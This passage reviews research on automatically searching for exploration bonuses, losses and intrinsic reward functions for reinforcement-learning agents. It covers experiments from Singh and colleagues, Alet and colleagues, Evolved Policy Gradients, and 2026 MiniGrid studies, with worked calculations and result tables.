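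The agent is a model-based learner. It counts what has followed each action in each state, turns the counts into estimated probabilities, and at every step plans the best policy under those estimates. The worm's possible locations depend on where the agent has already looked, but the agent plans as if the current observation contained everything relevant.

Agents rewarded with one point per worm ate only 1.1 worms on average. Until an agent eats its first worm, every action has the same value and it moves at random. Afterwards, its model predicts food where it last ate, although the new worm is always somewhere else. The model also predicts that an untried action will change nothing, so the agent has no reason to try one.

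The candidate rewards had two terms:

reward = β_F × (1 if the agent has just eaten) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The agent earns nothing from the second term for repeating an action immediately, and 0.95 β_c for repeating one it last took 20 steps ago.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
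| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Under the best reward, an action last taken 20 steps ago earns 0.94, more than six times as much as eating, so the agent searches the corridors systematically for its whole life. A bonus based on visit counts would eventually lose its influence, but this one persists, as does the agent's lack of memory. The reward only partly makes up for that lack. If the corridors join at their left ends, an agent that remembered where it had looked would need about nine steps per worm and could eat about 1,100 worms.

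The experiment shows that selection for food alone can favour a strong exploration bonus. It doesn't show that a search would create one from scratch, because Singh and colleagues supplied the term for neglected actions. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change this agent's behaviour, so the search had to find only their ratio and signs. The search sampled more finely where that helped but used no mutation or crossover, so it was not evolutionary in the technical sense.

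### Optimism instead of curiosity

A search can also find a reward function that makes agents explore without a term for novelty. Consider an agent with three levers. Lever A gives a reward of 0.2, B gives 0 and C gives 1, and each pull ends the episode. The agent keeps a Q-table that starts at zero. It always pulls the lever with the highest value, breaking ties alphabetically, and then moves that lever's value halfway towards the reward it receives. The next table compares the ordinary reward with the same reward minus 1.2 on every pull.

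| Pull | Ordinary reward: lever | Q(A), Q(B), Q(C) | Reward minus 1.2: lever | Q(A), Q(B), Q(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0, 0, 0 | – | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | A | 0.10, 0, 0 | A | −0.50, 0, 0 |
| 2 | A | 0.15, 0, 0 | B | −0.50, −0.60, 0 |
| 3 | A | 0.175, 0, 0 | C | −0.50, −0.60, −0.10 |
| 4 | A | 0.188, 0, 0 | C | −0.50, −0.60, −0.15 |

With the ordinary reward, the agent pulls A forever. With the penalty, the estimated value of each lever it tries drops below that of the untried ones, so it tries them all and then stays with C, whose value settles at −0.2. A penalty of 0.1 would be too small, because A would still yield 0.1 and its value would stay above that of the untried levers.

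The penalty has the same effect as starting the whole table at 1.2 and leaving the reward unchanged. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends this equivalence to neural networks that estimate Q-values. In a task that never ends, subtracting b from every reward corresponds to raising the starting values by b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 per step corresponds to raising every action's starting value by 1.

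A novelty bonus works differently because the agent gets it only after trying something. If the three levers gave an extra reward of 1/√N, the first pull of A would raise its value to 0.6, and this agent would again never pull B or C. Occasional random actions would lead it to try them. In a grid maze with a reward only at the goal, Sun and colleagues found that Q-learning learned faster with a negative shift than with a count-based bonus.

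So if a search lowers most of the values in a reward, it may have found optimism rather than curiosity. In Boxes, for example, a small penalty for hunger improved even the fitness-based reward. A simple control is to train agents on the task reward minus a constant and see how much of the benefit remains.

This route has two limits. First, the equivalence holds for learners that choose actions by estimated value, while PPO usually compares each outcome with an average, which cancels much of the effect of adding a constant to the reward. Second, a constant can do harm when the agent can end an episode early. On the lava grid, a penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.96 after discounting if the agent wanders for all 324 steps, so an agent that can't find the goal would do better to step into the lava at once.

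### Searching through 52,000 curiosity programs

Alet and colleagues gave their search much more freedom. Each candidate is a small program that receives each state, action and next state and returns a bonus. Its building blocks include stores of past observations, measures of distance, and neural networks that train as the agent acts. The same program can run on images or lists of joint angles because its networks adapt to the input. Programs built from these parts can express random network distillation and several other published methods, but not visit counts.

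Alet and colleagues limited programs to seven operations. They removed duplicates by running programs on the same made-up data and comparing the outputs, and they removed programs whose networks could reach a perfect score while ignoring the input. About 52,000 programs remained. They used each one to train PPO agents in a room that the agents saw as an image, and its fitness was the number of different cells the agents visited.

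Two further methods reduced the computation. The first was a simple model that predicted each program's score from how often the program used each operation. The search usually tried the program with the best prediction, but one time in ten it picked at random. The predictions correlated only moderately with the real scores (0.54), but in earlier data, testing programs in this order had found 88% of the top 1% after half of all programs were tested, so the search stopped after 26,000 programs. The second method ended a program's training early if it fell clearly behind the 625 best so far. The whole search took 13 GPU-days, split across 32 GPUs.

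About 0.5% of the programs were clearly better than the rest. The best, called FAST, has only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the resulting state. The bonus is the difference between the network's predictions for the old state and the new one. For example, an agent that usually walks forward in open space and turns at walls would earn a bonus for arriving at a wall. Unlike a visit count or an ordinary prediction error, FAST rewards moving between situations that call for different behaviour. Of the top 16 programs, 13 were variants of FAST. The other three were versions of a program so complicated that Alet and colleagues had trouble working out what it did.

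This is the best evidence that a search can invent new exploration bonuses. But the fitness was exploration itself, so the search did not have to discover that exploring is useful. A second, smaller search comes closer to that question. Using lunar lander, a game with a real task reward, Alet and colleagues tested 2,500 formulas for combining the bonus i with the task reward r. The winner was

[(1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r] / (1 + i)

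where t/T is the fraction of the agent's life that has passed. If i is 0.1 and r is 1, the agent receives 0.10 at the start of its life, 0.51 halfway through and 0.92 at the end. It ignores the task at first and then gradually turns to it. Here a search for task reward did choose early curiosity, although the bonus itself came from a preliminary program search and people had supplied the clock.

The programs also transferred well. More than 90% of those that were clearly good in the room were also good on lunar lander and on acrobot, a task with a two-part swinging arm. New agents then trained with the top 16 programs to control two simulated robots, with different observations and actions. The table gives ranges of one standard error around the average reward.

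| Bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Programs found by search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Three published methods | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The programs matched the published methods even though they weren't selected on either robot. The constants in the first row included −1, so a simple penalty doesn't explain the result. Each program had only two runs, but this is still a stronger test of transfer than most evolved rewards have had, because new agents learned very different tasks from scratch.

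Alet and colleagues describe the outer loop as working on an "evolutionary" scale, but it goes through a fixed list of programs in a clever order, without parents, mutation or crossover.

### Evolved Policy Gradients: a loss instead of a reward

In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) used evolution to search for a loss rather than a reward. A loss is the quantity that a learner reduces when it adjusts a network's weights. PPO calculates its loss from rewards with a fixed formula. Houthooft and colleagues replaced that formula with a neural network that reads up to 1,024 of the agent's most recent steps. An evolved loss replaces part of the learner, unlike an evolved reward, which any learner can use.

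The outer loop is the same kind of evolution strategy that Ferreira and colleagues used for reward networks. In each round, 64 noisy copies of the loss each train four new agents on random versions of a task, and the fitness is the agents' score at the end of training. Over 5,000 rounds, this takes 1.28 million training runs, or about 21 billion steps if each run lasts 16,384 steps, the length used on one of the tasks.

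In one test, a one-legged robot earned a reward for hopping in only one direction, forwards or backwards, and it could find out which only by trying. PPO agents often got stuck, while most agents with the evolved loss tried both directions and settled on the right one. In another test, a four-legged robot walked in several directions before heading for its target. The loss received the target's location, however, so this is weaker evidence that the robot was searching for information.

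It probably helped that fitness counted only the final score, so an agent lost nothing by hopping the wrong way early on. When Houthooft and colleagues also evolved the agents' starting weights, the agents often scored lower at first but higher at the end, which fits this explanation. However, the behaviour is a useful test between known alternatives rather than a general interest in novelty.

A loss evolved only on targets to the robot's right also trained new agents to reach targets on its left. Two methods that learn a policy or its starting weights largely failed on the left-hand targets. But performance with the evolved loss eventually collapsed when training ran longer than it had during evolution. Houthooft and colleagues fixed this by starting each training run during evolution from a policy trained in an earlier round.

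### A reward network trained by reinforcement learning

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments*, train the reward function in the outer loop with PPO instead of evolution. They treat the reward function as a second agent, whose action at each step is the reward it gives the learner. This second agent is a network with a memory of everything the learner has done so far. They call the method a black box because, as in evolution, the outer loop doesn't need to calculate how a change in the reward affects the learner's weights.

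On tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point, close a door or press a button without being told where the goal was. Each new policy trained for only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes. Policies trained with the learned rewards succeeded much more often than those trained with sparse or dense hand-written rewards, including on goal positions that were not used to train the reward network.

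The learned rewards still helped on new kinds of task, such as opening a drawer after training on windows and doors, but success was much lower than on the training tasks. The outer loop also used dense rewards as its objective, which someone still had to write by hand for the training tasks. The experiments measured success, not how widely the agents explored, so the network may have learned to guide the arm towards likely goals without rewarding curiosity.

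### Evolved bonuses in 2026

Two studies from 2026 use evolutionary algorithms on MiniGrid, a set of small worlds with keys, doors and boxes. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) evolves how the weights of three bonuses change during training. The first bonus rewards any action that changes the agent's position, its direction or what it carries, the second is the count-based novelty bonus, and the third rewards closeness to the goal. Each weight has five values spread over training, so the search evolves 15 numbers.

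Four evolutionary algorithms searched for these numbers on two tasks, and every winning schedule gave novelty the largest weight at the start. This fits the formula Alet and colleagues found, but the evidence is weak. On one task, the best fitness appeared in the random starting population and never improved, so evolution contributed nothing. Two of the algorithms returned one schedule and the other two returned another.

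The benefit was also uncertain. On the other task, the best schedule raised the average score from 0.67 to 0.74 over ten runs, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. Giving all three bonuses equal weight reduced the score to zero on both tasks. An agent can collect the first bonus forever by turning on the spot, so much of the search's effect may have been to keep the bonuses from overwhelming the task.

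Metoyer let the search choose between novelty and other events. Each candidate has four "needs", for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. Every need h starts at 0.5. The matching event lowers it, and it may grow back over time. The reward at each step is the drop in

w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

For each need, the search sets its weight, how far an event lowers the need, and how fast the need grows back. Metoyer used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidates from a normal distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. CMA-ES tested 120 candidates on two tasks, and a random search tested another 120. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, with 20 new runs per entry.

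| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridor (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Winner of random search | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Winner of CMA-ES | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Both winners did far better than the novelty bonus, including on the new task. The hand-designed reward did best there, but it was designed with the knowledge that only the key and the locked door mattered. The two winners did not differ significantly on the tasks used in the search. The CMA-ES winner did better on the new task, but comparing one winner from each method is not enough to show which method is better.

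The CMA-ES winner only partly rewards curiosity. In each episode, the first pickup earns 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.16, the first drop 0.24, the first opening or closing 0.10, and the first new view 0.14. Later views mostly recover the small losses from the need growing again, so the total for an episode can't exceed 0.64. More than three-quarters of that maximum comes from handling objects. As in Boxes, the search mainly rewarded manipulating things that lead to success, which it could do because Metoyer had put those events on the list.

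Metoyer then trained new agents with the same reward on DoorKey, but added an action that set all four needs to zero. An agent that uses this action at the start receives the full 0.64 at once, and then gets no added reward for the first pickup or the first door. The average success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.14, lower than with no added reward. The search could not reject rewards with this weakness because its environments did not include the action. Metoyer recommends including such shortcuts in the search, but designers can include only those they foresee.
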